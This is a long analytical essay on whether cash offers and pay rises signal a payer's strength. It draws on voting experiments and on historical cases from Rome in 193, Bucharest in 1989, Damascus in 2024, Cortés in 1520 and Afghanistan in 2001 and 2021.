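The candidate's ethnic group affected what listeners concluded from the cash. A candidate from the listener's own group had an advantage only when he handed out money. Kramon argues that people expect politicians to favor their own group, so news of a candidate's generosity is most useful to those who expect to benefit. Similarly, a soldier might learn more from a contender's gifts to the soldier's own regiment than from gifts to a rival one.

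The listeners' inference may also have been correct. In his dissertation, *Vote Buying and Accountability in Democratic Africa*, Kramon found that areas with more vote buying received more local projects after the election. This is only an association, since a politician might direct both cash and projects to places he cares about for other reasons. Either way, a voter who wants a road would be right to take the cash as a good sign.

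Kramon's voters take cash as a sign that a candidate is credible, whereas in Hanusch and Keefer's model the parties that pay most are those whose promises few people believe. Both can be true, since a candidate may start handing out cash because nobody trusts him, and people may begin to trust him after they see him do it. Hanusch and Keefer treat credibility as fixed, so their model leaves out this second step.

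For an official, the second step would change the value of the contingent reward. Suppose he has the commander's stakes and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the payer would honor a promise of $100,000. His threshold belief without any cash is 0.67. If he hears that the payer has been generous to other officers and raises his estimate to 90 percent, his threshold falls to 0.61. He is now easier to recruit, although he has received nothing and hasn't changed his view of who will win.

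Offering voters cash can make them think less of a candidate. In a laboratory experiment in Nairobi, 288 participants chose between two computer-simulated candidates who would divide a common fund among everyone. One of them first spent part of the fund on his campaign. When ballots were secret and that money went on general expenses, 43 percent of participants thought he was the more likely of the two to provide public services. When he used it to offer cash to some of the poorer voters, only 24 percent did. Participants already knew how each candidate would divide the fund after winning, so the cash gave them no information about his future generosity, and they seem to have taken it as evidence about his character.

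### Handouts and the chance of winning

Kramon's listeners learned what a candidate might do with power, but an official choosing sides also wants to know whether the payer will gain power. *Buying Audiences* (2018), Paula Muñoz's study of Peru, comes closer to that question. It argues that where parties are weak, candidates use gifts to bring poor people to their rallies, because a large crowd suggests to other voters, donors and activists that the candidate can win.

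The gifts might have this effect even if everyone knew why the crowd had come. Filling a square takes money and organization, and a hopeless candidate may have neither. But if he can borrow enough to fill it once, the crowd is weak evidence of his chances. In Muñoz's account, many of the people who draw the conclusion received no gift, while those in the crowd know exactly what it took to get them there.

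Guardado and Wantchekon (2018), in *Do electoral handouts affect voting behavior?*, found little correlation between handouts and votes in African elections, which casts doubt on whether handouts change elections. In his dissertation, Kramon found a much larger effect in Kenya, estimating that cash influenced the choice of about 20 percent of voters in 2007. He used a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones, so they can admit to something embarrassing.

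Cash could win votes even if surveys find only a weak correlation between the two. For example, a candidate might give cash only to people who lean against him and raise his support among them from 30 to 50 percent. If his support among everyone else is also 50 percent, a survey will find no correlation between cash and votes, even though the cash persuaded a fifth of the people who got it.

It is also possible that cash persuades people only when one side pays. Kramon's listeners heard about a single imaginary candidate. In a real campaign, a voter may get 500 shillings from each of two rivals, and the money then gives him no reason to prefer either. Guardado and Wantchekon's result is closer to what happens when everyone pays. A general courted by both sides in a civil war is probably in the same situation.

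### What the recipient is unsure of

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because their participants were uncertain about different things. Cryder's volunteers didn't know how dangerous an unfamiliar procedure was, and Kramon's listeners didn't know whether a politician would remember them. The pharmacy students and the Swedes had other information about their decisions, and the money appears to have added little to it.

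An official in a crisis may be unsure of the danger, the payer's honesty and the outcome, and a single offer can change his mind about all three. Suppose an offer of $50,000 raises his estimate of the payer's chances from 45 to 55 percent, which would normally be enough to persuade him to join. If the offer also makes him think that the penalty for joining a loser is $300,000 instead of $200,000, his threshold for joining rises to 58 percent, and he refuses even though he thinks the payer is stronger than he did before.

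A contender knows better than the official how much is left in his own treasury and which other officers have agreed to join him, so the official can learn about both from his offer. But the commander of the palace guard may know better than any contender whether his men will fight. If the outcome depends on that, the commander can learn little from an offer about who will win.

The evidence that people consider what the payer knows is thin. Cryder's third experiment suggests that they do, at least when someone tells them that the payment reflects the risk. In a further sample of 1,001 Swedes, Schneider and colleagues told some that researchers had helped run the vaccine payments and others that the Public Health Agency had. What they were told made no detectable difference to how safe they thought the vaccines were, perhaps because they trusted both or because the payment meant little to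 them whoever made it.

None of these studies tested officials choosing sides in a crisis. Participants had at most a medical procedure or a vote at stake, and many were only imagining the choice. They also had time to think, and Cryder's volunteers could look up the risks before they answered. An officer who asks about a bribe, however, may reveal to his own side that he has received one.

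## Payers who lost: Rome 193, Bucharest 1989, Damascus 2024

Participants in these experiments risked little if they misjudged a payer, but soldiers and officials in real crises have risked their lives on the same judgment. In March 193, Didius Julianus promised the Roman emperor's bodyguards 25,000 sesterces each, and a soldier killed him 66 days later. Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist ruler, announced higher wages on 21 December 1989 and fled the next day. Bashar al-Assad raised his soldiers' pay on 4 December 2024 and lost Damascus four days later.

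Once in power, these rulers paid people who already served them, at least in name. Each recipient had to decide whether to stand by the ruler or abandon him. The formula from the Taliban example still applies if joining the payer means standing by him. The threshold belief is then the lowest probability of the ruler's survival at which a recipient does better by staying at his post.

As with a bribe, money that the recipient keeps whether he stays or leaves does not change his threshold for leaving. A pay rise that starts next month is a contingent reward rather than cash, because he will get it only if he stays and the ruler is still in power to pay it.

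### An auction in Rome

On 28 March 193, soldiers of the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's bodyguard, killed the emperor Pertinax after a reign of 87 days. He had promised each of them 12,000 sesterces when he took power. According to Cassius Dio's *Roman History* (1927 translation), he paid all of it, although he had found only a million sesterces in the treasury and had to sell his predecessor's belongings. But he had also stopped the Guard from plundering.

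Two men then bid for the soldiers' support. Flavius Sulpicianus, the city prefect, was inside the camp, and Julianus, a rich former consul, stood at the gates. Soldiers carried each man's offer to the other. The bids rose gradually to 20,000 sesterces a man, about what Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus had once given. Julianus then raised the offer by 5,000 in a single bid, shouting the figure and showing it on his fingers. The Guard let him in and proclaimed him emperor.

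The soldiers may have rejected Sulpicianus out of fear rather than because Julianus offered 5,000 sesterces more. Sulpicianus was Pertinax's father-in-law, and Dio writes that the soldiers were afraid he would avenge the murder, a fear that Julianus had encouraged. In Herodian's *History of the Roman Empire* (1961 translation), they turn Sulpicianus away for that reason. A guardsman who expected Sulpicianus to execute him had no reason to accept his 20,000 sesterces, or even a larger offer.

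Julianus's bid showed the guardsmen that he was rich, or claimed to be, but gave them little evidence of whether he would last. That depended on how the frontier legions reacted and whether the Guard would fight for him, and the guardsmen knew more than he did about their own willingness to fight.

The historian Barthold Niebuhr could not believe that the two men had bid against each other. The Perseids entry on Julianus replies that Dio was in Rome and attended the senate that same night. Dio is therefore a very good witness to the senate's meeting, but he was not at the camp and must have heard about the bidding from others.

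Dio was also an enemy of Julianus. He had often proved him guilty of offences in court, had received honours from Pertinax, and writes that the senators feared and hated the new emperor. In his account, Julianus gorged himself in the palace while Pertinax's corpse still lay there. The Historia Augusta's *Life of Didius Julianus* (1921 translation), part of a collection of imperial biographies that historians use with caution, calls the story of an extravagant first-day banquet false and says he ate little and was in low spirits. Herodian is as hostile as Dio and calls Julianus a "cowardly and wretched old man". These writers mostly agree on the sequence of events, which deserves more trust than their descriptions of his character.

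Dio records that on the day after the auction, a crowd outside the senate-house called Julianus a stealer of the empire. When he promised them money, they shouted back, "We don't want it! We won't take it!" Dio explains that they resented the suggestion that they could be bribed. They could resent this whether or not they thought Julianus was weak, so the offer could have backfired without changing anyone's estimate of his chances.

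According to Dio, Julianus courted the senators with promises, favours and banquets, and they suspected him of servile flattery. Dio adds that sensible men regard excessive generosity as trickery. He was one of the senators Julianus courted, but he wrote this knowing how the reign had ended.

### Did Julianus pay?

The ancient writers disagree about whether the Guard got its money. Herodian writes that Julianus had lied about his wealth and that the treasury was empty, so he could not keep his promise and the soldiers were furious. In the Historia Augusta, he promises 25,000 sesterces and gives 30,000. Dio mentions no default, and he would presumably have been glad to report one, but this part of his history survives in abridged form, so his silence doesn't prove much.

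Herodian's version is at least arithmetically plausible. The million sesterces that Pertinax found would have paid only 40 men at Julianus's price. Even if the Guard had only 5,000 men, Julianus owed them 125 million.

An unpaid debt can give a soldier a reason to defend the debtor, because he cannot collect if the debtor dies. This works only while he expects to be paid eventually, and in Herodian's account the guardsmen had stopped expecting it. When Severus's army approached, Julianus gathered his own money, his friends' money and what was left in the temples and the treasury, and gave the Guard large sums. Herodian says they felt no gratitude, because they thought he was only paying what he owed them.

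By the formula, the soldiers were right to be unmoved. The late payment settled an old claim and offered nothing more for fighting. It even removed one reason to keep Julianus alive. If the Historia Augusta is right, the soldiers had received more than he promised and had even less to gain from him by June. On either account the Guard had money from Julianus and did not fight for him, so the dispute over payment has little effect on the lesson.

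### The frontier armies

Three provincial governors, each with three legions, now tried to take control: Septimius Severus on the Danube, Pescennius Niger in Syria and Clodius Albinus in Britain. In Herodian's account, the trouble over payment encouraged two of them. Niger tells his troops that the Guard is unreliable because Julianus has not paid it, and Severus tells his troops that the Guard no longer trusts the man who bought the empire.

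Ancient historians often composed such speeches themselves, and the timing makes this one harder to accept. Meckler's *Didius Julianus (193 A.D.)* dates the declarations of Severus and Albinus to shortly after the news of Pertinax's death. That would have left little time for Julianus to break his promise, for the soldiers to lose patience and for the news to reach the Danube. Perhaps men who had already decided to revolt used the broken promise to justify it.

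In his speech, Severus gives his soldiers a better reason for confidence. He says that even if the Guard loved Julianus, his own men outnumber it and have trained in constant fighting. The soldiers could check this themselves without knowing anything about Julianus's finances.

Severus also gave his troops cash before marching on Rome, and he won over neighbouring provinces with what Herodian describes as lavish promises. An observer who knew only that both men were paying soldiers could not have predicted which would win.

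Julianus first had the senate declare Severus a public enemy and, according to Dio, sent men to kill him. The envoys he sent to stop Severus's advance defected. As Severus came closer, Julianus offered him half the empire and asked the senate to make him co-ruler. According to the Historia Augusta, Severus answered that he would rather be Julianus's enemy than his colleague, and he suspected that the envoy who brought the offer had orders to murder him.

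Half an empire is a huge amount to offer, but Julianus was about to lose all of it, so he gave up little by offering half. Herodian writes that once the senators could see he was terrified and in despair, they abandoned him for Severus. They may have inferred this from his behaviour as much as from his offer.

Severus had made a similar offer himself. Before setting out, he wrote to Albinus and appointed him Caesar, or junior emperor. Dio says that Albinus believed he would share the rule and stayed in Britain. Severus was also offering a share of power he did not yet hold, and Herodian considers the offer a deception. But Albinus accepted it from a general backed by an army, while Severus refused Julianus, whose soldiers were being trained to dig trenches.

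### The Guard's decision

The guardsmen could see discouraging signs in the last weeks. Dio watched the preparations and admits that the senators sometimes laughed. The Guard had grown used to soft living, sailors summoned from the fleet could not drill, and the elephants threw off their riders. Julianus fitted the palace with strong doors so that he could shut himself in after a defeat. The Historia Augusta adds that guardsmen hired substitutes to do their work.

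Dio writes that the Guard deserted Julianus because the men were worn out by labour, alarmed at Severus's approach, and convinced by his letters that they would suffer no harm if they gave up Pertinax's killers and kept the peace. His explanation doesn't mention money. The men arrested the killers and told a consul. The senate then condemned Julianus to death, and he died on 1 June. Herodian agrees about the motive, writing that the Guard deserted "in terror of Severus".

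Severus had offered the Praetorians safety as a contingent reward, which required almost nothing of him. Julianus was in no position to protect anyone. In Herodian's account, Severus also promised their officers rich rewards for bringing the men over to him, and led the men to expect that they would remain the emperor's bodyguard. He told them to come out unarmed. When they did, his soldiers surrounded them, stripped them of their uniforms and drove them away, and he threatened to execute any he found within a hundred miles of Rome.

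So the guardsmen were right about who would win but misjudged what he would do for them afterwards. They did keep their lives, which they might have lost if they had fought.

### Wages from a balcony

Ceaușescu's payment reached a much larger, mostly civilian audience. A revolt had begun in the western city of Timișoara on 16 December 1989, and on the evening of 20 December he spoke about it on radio and television. The communist youth newspaper printed the speech the next day as *Cuvîntarea tovarășului Nicolae Ceaușescu* (Scînteia Tineretului, 1989). He referred to "grave events" and blamed hooligans who had attacked state institutions. Hall (2009) writes in *21 decembrie 1989*, a chapter from a 1996 dissertation, that viewers took his agitation as a sign of panic and concluded that something serious must have happened.

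At midday on 21 December, almost 100,000 workers stood in the centre of Bucharest to hear Ceaușescu speak. The authorities had picked them from the city's large factories, and the workers usually treated such events as a few hours off work. This time, according to one account that Hall quotes, they entered the square in an "ill-omened silence" after police had checked most people's papers. A few minutes into his speech, a commotion stopped Ceaușescu. Television viewers heard screams and shouts of "Timișoara" and saw the confusion on his face before the broadcast cut out. It resumed about three minutes later, and he announced that the party leadership had approved higher minimum wages and pensions that morning.

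Sources report the sums differently. The most detailed list is in *The Romanian Revolution of December 1989*, which gives these increases from 1 January 1990:

| Payment | Announced change |
|---|---|
| Minimum wage | 200 lei more |
| Pensions | 100 lei more |
| Social aid | 300 lei |
| Child allowance | 30–50 lei |
| Birth allowance | 1,000–2,000 lei |

The blog post *21 december 1989* (2014) gives 100 lei a month for the minimum wage. The longer list gives that amount for pensions, so the blogger may have confused the two, and 200 is the safer figure.

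Neither sum was large. *Ultimul an din viața Elenei Ceaușescu*, a book about the last year of Ceaușescu's wife, cites a November 1989 report in Le Monde that put the average wage at 2,500 to 3,000 lei a month. A worker on the minimum wage would have needed a year to collect 2,400 lei from the promised raise, a little less than one month's average pay. Ceaușescu died before the first payment, which was at least 11 days away when he promised the raise.

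If the leadership approved the rise that morning, Ceaușescu had planned to announce it before anyone interrupted him, though some of the crowd may have seen it as a frightened man's reply to hecklers. Such increases were not unusual for him. On 9 December, a week before the revolt began, the party newspaper Scânteia (1989) was already reporting telegrams of gratitude for a decree that raised student grants. Because he also granted increases in quiet weeks, this one is weak evidence of how secure his position was.

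The shouts Hall records were about Timișoara and Ceaușescu, not pay. Protests spread through Transylvania's cities that afternoon. Hall thinks the broadcast did irreparable damage but says nobody can know how much the image of a frightened ruler influenced viewers. They heard the shouts, saw Ceaușescu's face and learned about the wages within a few minutes, so it is very hard to say what the wages added.

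Even the cause of the commotion is disputed. Many accounts attribute it to a firecracker, but foreign correspondents reported that day that police had fired tear gas at demonstrators trying to enter the square. Police radio transcripts suggest that large groups were shouting slogans near the square before the rally began. If so, people in Bucharest were already turning against Ceaușescu before he reached the balcony.

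Later writers have been more certain. The Center for History and New Media's *Video of Ceausescu's Last Speech, December 1989* presents the speech as the moment when ordinary Romanians saw the regime's weakness, and describes a guard hustling Ceausescu off the balcony, but Hall says he finished speaking. In Google Arts & Culture's *Bucharest, city of victory*, a commentator says the booing paralysed him. These are reasonable interpretations of the footage, but they were made with knowledge the crowd didn't have, that he would flee the next day.

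The army's change of sides on 22 December did more to end Ceaușescu's rule than anything the workers in the square decided, and the higher minimum wage he offered was not aimed at army officers. If he was trying to buy his survival, he offered the money to the wrong people.

### Half as much again in Damascus

Assad did offer the army more money, decreeing a 50 percent raise on 4 December 2024 for career soldiers but not conscripts. By then, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had taken Aleppo, the largest city in the north, in an offensive of only a few days. They took Hama on 5 December and entered Damascus on 8 December, and Assad flew to Russia.

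Assad had granted a similar pay rise in February 2024, when the front lines had barely moved for years. A soldier could reasonably have attributed that one to inflation, which had made his salary almost worthless. The December decree came in a week when his side was losing cities. Those losses probably alarmed him, and he did not need the decree to see that his side was in trouble.

The rise was also a weak inducement. According to reports at the time, ordinary soldiers earned a few tens of dollars a month. Suppose a career soldier earned $40, so that the rise was worth $20 a month, or $240 if he expected to draw it for a year. If his total stakes were equivalent to $10,000 and his threshold was 0.60, the rise, as a contingent reward, would lower his threshold to about 0.59. The loss of Aleppo could easily have lowered his estimate of Assad's chances by 20 or 30 percentage points.

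The decree offered conscripts no inducement, so for them it was only evidence of what the regime feared and how much it valued them. One conscript posted near Homs told Reuters after the collapse that his outpost should have had nine men but had three, because others had bribed officers to let them off duty. As the rebels approached, he changed into civilian clothes and walked away. Other soldiers told reporters that their commanders had disappeared or had told them to go home.

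The pay decree plays little part in these accounts of the collapse. The men often mention low pay, but as a grievance that had built up over years. They had good reason to stress their reluctance, since they were speaking in a country that the rebels now controlled. Still, it is easy to see why a man with two comrades and no commander would not stay for a raise, even if he was due to receive it.

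Assad was paying soldiers to serve, but soldiers at the Homs outpost were bribing their officers for permission to be absent. Being away from the army was therefore worth more to them than their wages. Four days of higher pay could not have changed that, and few soldiers, if any, can have received it.

### Which came first

Three rulers who paid and fell can't show whether paying is dangerous. Like incumbents in American elections, rulers often spend because they are already in danger, so those who raise pay would fall more often than others even if the money helped them. To see how misleading this pattern can be, suppose there are 1,000 secure rulers and 100 threatened ones, and a pay rise makes both kinds safer.

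| Ruler | Number | Number who fall | Share who fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, raises pay | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Secure, doesn't | 900 | 27 | 3% |
| Threatened, raises pay | 80 | 36 | 45% |
| Threatened, doesn't | 20 | 12 | 60% |

Of the 180 rulers who raise pay, 38 (21 percent) fall, compared with 39 (4 percent) of the 920 who don't. Those who raise pay fall five times as often, even though the money lowers the risk for each of them.

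A pay rise should therefore worry an official who knows nothing else about his ruler. His estimate of the chance that the ruler will fall should rise from 7 percent to 21 percent. But if he already knows that the ruler is in danger, he starts at 48 percent, and the pay rise should lower his estimate slightly, to 45 percent. A Syrian officer who had followed the fall of Aleppo already knew of the danger, so the pay rise gave him no reason to think the ruler's fall more likely.

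Statistical research on coups has the same problem. In *Military Spending and the Risks of Coups d'État*, Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler (2007) treat the threat of a coup as extortion by the army and find that governments at high risk respond by spending more on the military.

Gabriel Leon (2014), in *Loyalty for Sale?*, tries to get around this by comparing successful and failed coups. In both cases the army was willing to attempt a coup, and success often depends on luck. Leon finds that military spending rises more after successful coups than after failed ones, and that coups are more likely where military spending is low as a share of the economy. He concludes that armies may seize power partly to increase their funding.

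If that is right, money can buy some loyalty, and the rulers in most danger from their own officers are those who have underpaid them for years. That would not show that a sudden raise can make up for years of low pay. Military budgets also cover tanks and fuel, so they are only a rough measure of officers' pay. Leon also studies armies that overthrow their own governments, whereas Julianus and Assad faced armies from outside, and their own soldiers could bring them down just by ceasing to fight.

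A pay rise is also less reliable than the intervention in the regime-change game. That intervention works because every opponent interprets it the same way, but nothing led the Syrian rebels to a shared interpretation of Assad's decree.

### A king who paid and survived

King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia spent far more than any of these rulers and kept his throne until he died in 2015. In February 2011, after uprisings had removed the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, he announced benefits worth about $37 billion. In March he added a package that most reports put at about $93 billion. It included 60,000 new jobs in the Interior Ministry, which runs the police, along with housing, bonuses and a minimum wage for public employees.

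The Saudi king's promises were credible, although their size alone makes him look frightened. Within a month he promised about $130 billion, to be spent over several years. That was more than $4,500 for each of the kingdom's roughly 28 million residents. But Saudi Arabia had more than $400 billion in foreign reserves and oil was selling for over $100 a barrel, so he could keep his promises and still pay his soldiers. He also made them before any city had fallen or any regiment had deserted.

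His survival doesn't prove that the money worked. Activists had called for a "day of rage" on 11 March, but the government banned demonstrations beforehand and filled Riyadh with police. Almost nobody turned up there, although protests continued among the Shia minority in the east. The larger package came on 18 March, so it can't have caused the low turnout in Riyadh. It may have discouraged later protests, or rewarded the police for preventing this one.

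The February package came early enough to have helped, but so did the ban and the police. A Saudi officer who watched all this would have learned that the king took the danger seriously. He would also have seen that the king could afford the package, though he probably knew that already from the price of oil.

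## Payers who won: Mexico 1520, Afghanistan 2001 and 2021

King Abdullah was secure when he paid. Three other payers handed out money while the outcome was still uncertain, and won: Hernán Cortés in Mexico in 1520, the United States in Afghanistan in 2001, and the Taliban in Afghanistan in 2021. In each case the recipients may have taken the money as a sign of who would win, but the victories alone do not show that they did.

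### Gold for Narváez's men

In 1519 Cortés sailed from Cuba under a commission from its governor, Diego Velázquez, but then stopped answering to him. By the spring of 1520 he was in Mexico City, holding the Aztec ruler Montezuma prisoner. Velázquez sent Pánfilo de Narváez with nineteen ships, 1,400 soldiers and over twenty cannon to capture Cortés. Cortés marched against Narváez with 266 men.

These figures come from Bernal Díaz del Castillo's *The Discovery and Conquest of Mexico* (1928 translation). Díaz was one of the 266 and wrote decades later. He knew what happened in Narváez's camp only by hearsay, though he could have asked men who were there, since much of that army later served beside him.

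Narváez first sent a priest and a notary to demand the surrender of Cortés's garrison on the coast. Its commander had Indian porters carry them to Mexico City in net hammocks. Cortés treated them as guests for two days and gave them small ingots and jewels of gold. Díaz del Castillo writes that they had set out as "fierce lions" and went back tame. Besides the gold, they had seen one large town after another on the way. They told Cortés that Narváez was unpopular with his captains and, saying that "gifts break rocks", advised sending the captains gold too.

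A friar then carried gold ingots and chains into Narváez's camp. One recipient was a gunner, whose brother brought him the gold. Another was a judge, Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, who had tried to stop the expedition before it left Cuba. The gold made him more outspoken in a view he already held, and he praised Cortés so openly that Narváez put him on a ship and sent him away.

Andrés de Duero, one of Narváez's senior men, had helped Cortés get his command in return for a share of the profits, and now came to collect it. Cortés promised him great wealth and a command equal to his own, and loaded his two servants with gold. As Duero was leaving, Cortés added that if he broke their agreement, he would be the first to feel Cortés's lance. Duero laughed and said he would keep it. Because he received an up-front payment, the promise of a contingent reward and a threat in the same visit, nobody can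 tell which of them influenced him, or whether any of them was needed to persuade him.

### A generous leader and a mean one

Narváez's men compared him with Cortés. Montezuma had sent gold and cloth to Narváez's camp, hoping that Narváez would free him. Narváez kept all of it and loudly told his steward to make sure that not a single mantle went missing. Meanwhile, everyone who visited Cortés came back richer. Díaz del Castillo says Narváez's camp was soon "more than half mutinous".

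Cortés made sure people saw the gold. His soldiers wore chains and collars of it, and some of Narváez's leading men wanted to negotiate because Cortés's side looked so rich. When Cortés sent a captain, Juan Velázquez de León, to visit Narváez's camp, the captain wanted to leave his jewellery behind, but Cortés insisted that he take it.

The display proved that Mexico was rich, but that was a reason to conquer it under either leader. Salvatierra, one of Narváez's officers, was delighted to hear that Cortés had collected gold worth more than 700,000 pesos, because he expected a share. The gold helped Cortés only with men who thought he would share more of it than Narváez would. As an invented example, suppose a soldier expects Narváez to divide a tenth of the gold among his 1,400 men, and Cortés to divide half of it among both armies. The soldier would expect 50 pesos if Narváez won and about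 210 if Cortés won.

In the formula, a stingy leader lowers S, the value of staying loyal if the old side survives, and a generous rival raises R, the contingent reward. With the Taliban commander's stakes, cutting S from 100 to zero and doubling R lowers the threshold belief from 0.60 to 0.40 without changing the recipient's estimate of who will win.

The comparison made Cortés look better than he did to his own soldiers, who believed he had cheated them when he divided Montezuma's treasure. Some took 100 pesos and demanded the rest, and others refused so small a share. When Narváez landed, Cortés gave them more gold to keep them on his side, and Díaz del Castillo remarks that he gave it as if it were his own property rather than what he owed them. Three deserters had told Narváez about this discontent, but the chains probably impressed his camp more than the deserters did.

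There is little sign that the gold made anyone expect Cortés to win a battle. On the last day, Narváez's captains told him it was foolish to think Cortés would dare to attack with the "three cats" he commanded. They may not have meant it, since they were standing in the rain and wanted to go indoors. The Indian ruler of Cempoala, the town where Narváez had camped, did foresee the attack. He warned Narváez that Cortés would come when he least expected it and kill him. The ruler knew Cortés from the year before, and gifts seem to have had nothing to do with his fear of him.

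### Two bounties

Both leaders offered their own soldiers money before the fight. Narváez publicly promised 2,000 pesos to whoever killed Cortés or his captain Gonzalo de Sandoval. Cortés promised 3,000 pesos to the first man to lay hands on Narváez, 2,000 to the second and 1,000 to the third. A fuller text of the passage, published online as Díaz del Castillo (2004), includes Cortés's reason: "so that we could easily see the riches that were within our reach".

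Cortés deliberately used the reward as evidence of how much his men stood to gain. It was little evidence of their chances, because he would owe the 3,000 pesos only if they captured Narváez, and a commander who expected to lose could have promised as much. He gave them a separate reason for confidence when he said that Narváez's men would not resist for long, because Cortés could make them richer than Narváez could. He did not mention that he already had friends in the other camp. Díaz del Castillo thought this omission very astute, since men who knew about the friends might have relied on them and fought less hard.

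Cortés's men attacked at night, in the rain. The gunners had time for only four shots, one of which killed three men. The gunner who had taken the gold may have been slow on purpose, but the surprise is enough to explain why they fired so few. Elsewhere Narváez's men fought hard. They drove Sandoval's party back down the steps of the temple where Narváez had his quarters, and gave up only after a tall soldier set fire to the thatched roof. Two other groups held out until Cortés's men brought up the captured cannon.

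Duero missed all this, and so did Agustín Bermúdez, the camp's chief constable, to whom Cortés had also sent gold. They came in after daybreak with forty horsemen whom Narváez had posted on the road, and kissed Cortés's hands. Both had helped him earlier by talking Narváez out of arresting Cortés's messengers. But neither had to risk his life for Cortés while the result was in doubt, and Cortés still had to send two officers with more promises to persuade the horsemen to come in.

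Cortés went on paying Narváez's men after he had defeated them. He gave their captains the jewels and food that the Indians had brought him, and made his own men return the horses and swords they had captured. When his own men complained, he answered that the newcomers were many and might otherwise rise up and kill them. He then promised the newcomers riches and led more than 1,300 men back to Mexico City, which was in revolt. Díaz del Castillo was certain that none of Narváez's men would have gone if they had known how powerful the city was. Within days the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out, inflicting heavy losses.

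### Cash and bombs in 2001

The CIA's first payment in Afghanistan was an unusually large pile of $500,000, which the agency's team leader, in Woodward's account, also meant to show that the Americans were serious. The next day he put $1 million in front of Mohammed Fahim, the Northern Alliance's military commander. Fahim welcomed him, then asked when the United States was "really going to start to attack".

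Fahim's question was sensible, because the same CIA officer had been bringing the Alliance bags of cash since the 1990s and no American army had ever followed. Fahim needed the money for about 10,000 fighters, many of them poorly equipped. But a government about to go to war can easily spare $1 million, and so can one that wants somebody else to do the fighting. The payment was therefore only weak evidence that an American army would follow this time, with a likelihood ratio not much above 1.

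By October 3 the team had given the Alliance at least $1.7 million. Later that month, while the bombing of the Taliban's front lines was still light, the team leader warned Washington that the Alliance was losing confidence and thought it was already seeing everything the Americans could do. The Alliance's leaders had the cash, and its troops were waiting in new uniforms, but they still judged American strength by the bombing. Heavy bombing of the Taliban's positions began soon afterwards and restored the Alliance's prospects.

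The CIA calculated that it spent only $70 million in cash on the ground, including some for field hospitals. President Bush called this a bargain, but the figure leaves out the cost of the aircraft and bombs. Crediting the $70 million with the victory assumes that the money could have achieved it without the bombing.

Prices varied widely. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the going rate for warlords was $100,000, twice the figure Woodward gives for a commander with hundreds of fighters. Some agreements paid several hundred thousand dollars, but only if the recipient moved a force from one place to another.

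Many payments came too late to have much influence on anyone's view of the war, though they could still determine what the recipients did next and for whom. On November 13, 2001, just after Kabul had fallen, Pashtun commanders collected stacks of dollars and rupees at two safe houses in the Pakistani city of Peshawar. If a commander already gave the Americans a 95 percent chance of defeating the Taliban, an offer with a likelihood ratio of 2 would have raised his estimate only to 97 percent.

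Haji Mohammed Zaman, a warlord from eastern Afghanistan, took a small offer as an insult. A CIA officer in Peshawar asked whether he was prepared to kill al Qaeda's Arabs, and when he nodded, handed him $10,000 and a satellite phone. "Is that all?" Zaman demanded. He must have known that the United States could afford more. A small offer from a payer known to be rich is evidence that the payer places a low value on the recipient, and Zaman seems to have interpreted it that way.

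### The men who did not deliver

A month later the Americans depended on two warlords, Zaman and Hazrat Ali, to trap Osama bin Laden in the mountains of Tora Bora. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Tora Bora Revisited* (2009), the CIA had paid both, and together they fielded about 2,000 men. The American officer commanding the special operations troops there, who uses the pen name Dalton Fury, said in a BBC report that Ali received $4 million and Zaman, whom Britain supported, $2 million. RAWA (2010), an Afghan women's organisation, republished the report. These sums are larger than any going rate, and together would come to $3,000 for each of the 2,000 men if the warlords had passed it all on. The Los Angeles Times reported that Zaman did not even send his troops food, blankets or ammunition.

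Fury said only a tenth of the promised troops arrived. Those who came went back down the mountain every night and left the Americans alone in al Qaeda's territory. On December 11 Zaman announced that al Qaeda wanted to surrender and asked for a ceasefire. The Americans reluctantly paused the bombing overnight. Nobody surrendered, and as many as 800 fighters escaped, according to intelligence estimates. Bin Laden walked out to Pakistan around December 16.

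These recipients had good reason to think that the payer was winning. The Taliban had lost the country, and American aircraft were making up to 100 strikes a day on the mountains in front of them. But Ali and Zaman were already on the American side, so expecting it to win gave them no further reason to attack. Suppose a warlord valued the followers he would lose in storming the caves at $500,000. He would keep the millions he had already received whether or not he attacked. Washington was also offering $25 million for bin Laden, but if the warlord saw only a 1 percent chance of collecting it, the offer was worth $250,000 to him, half the loss he expected from attacking.

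He may have had another offer. Henry Crumpton, who ran the CIA's campaign, alleged that al Qaeda paid some of the warlords to let bin Laden through. If so, this is the clearest case in either Afghan war of a payment that worked purely as an inducement, because nobody who took al Qaeda's money that December could have thought it a sign that al Qaeda was about to win. But al Qaeda was asking for much less than a change of sides. It needed a few men to look away for a night, and they could do that while officially remaining allies of the United States.

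The allegation comes from the people who lost bin Laden, and there are other explanations. Crumpton himself told President Bush at the time that the Afghan forces were "tired and cold" and not invested in the hunt. Gary Schroen, another senior CIA officer, thought many of them sympathised with bin Laden. The American command had also turned down requests for its own troops to block the passes, and Biddle thinks the lack of trained and motivated ground troops probably let al Qaeda escape. Blaming the warlords is a convenient way to excuse that decision, though they may also have cheated.

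### Surrenders at $150 a man

In 2021 the Taliban were the payers. A Press Herald report published as Kabul fell that August traces the collapse to deals made in villages early in 2020. It is based on interviews with more than a dozen members of the Afghan forces. The Taliban were offering government troops money for their weapons, though Afghan officials often called the deals ceasefires. The deals spread to districts and then to provincial capitals. In the western province of Herat, a single night of negotiation led the governor, senior security officials and hundreds of troops to resign.

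In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban, in Doha, to withdraw completely. An Afghan special forces officer said that some of those who first met the Taliban "just wanted the money". Others, he said, took the American commitment as an "assurance" that the Taliban would return to power, and wanted to be on the winning side. He was describing other men's motives, and as an officer of a defeated army he had reasons to blame both greedy colleagues and a departing ally. Still, his account treats the money as an inducement and the American withdrawal as the evidence that the Taliban would win.

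The timing of the surrenders supports him. The Taliban had been offering money for over a year when President Biden announced in April 2021 that American troops would leave that summer without conditions. Surrenders had been increasing slowly, and they multiplied after the announcement. In 2001, with the sides reversed, payments also had little visible effect until the front line broke. The Taliban may also have raised their offers in spring 2021, and there is no good record of prices to rule this out.

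The only price that a named recipient quoted was very low, at $150. Bacha, a 34-year-old police commander near Kandahar, had been retreating for more than three months. He reminded a reporter that when the two of them last met, the Taliban had been offering that much to anyone who would surrender and join them, and he asked what the price was now. He wasn't joking, and several of his men leaned forward to hear the answer.

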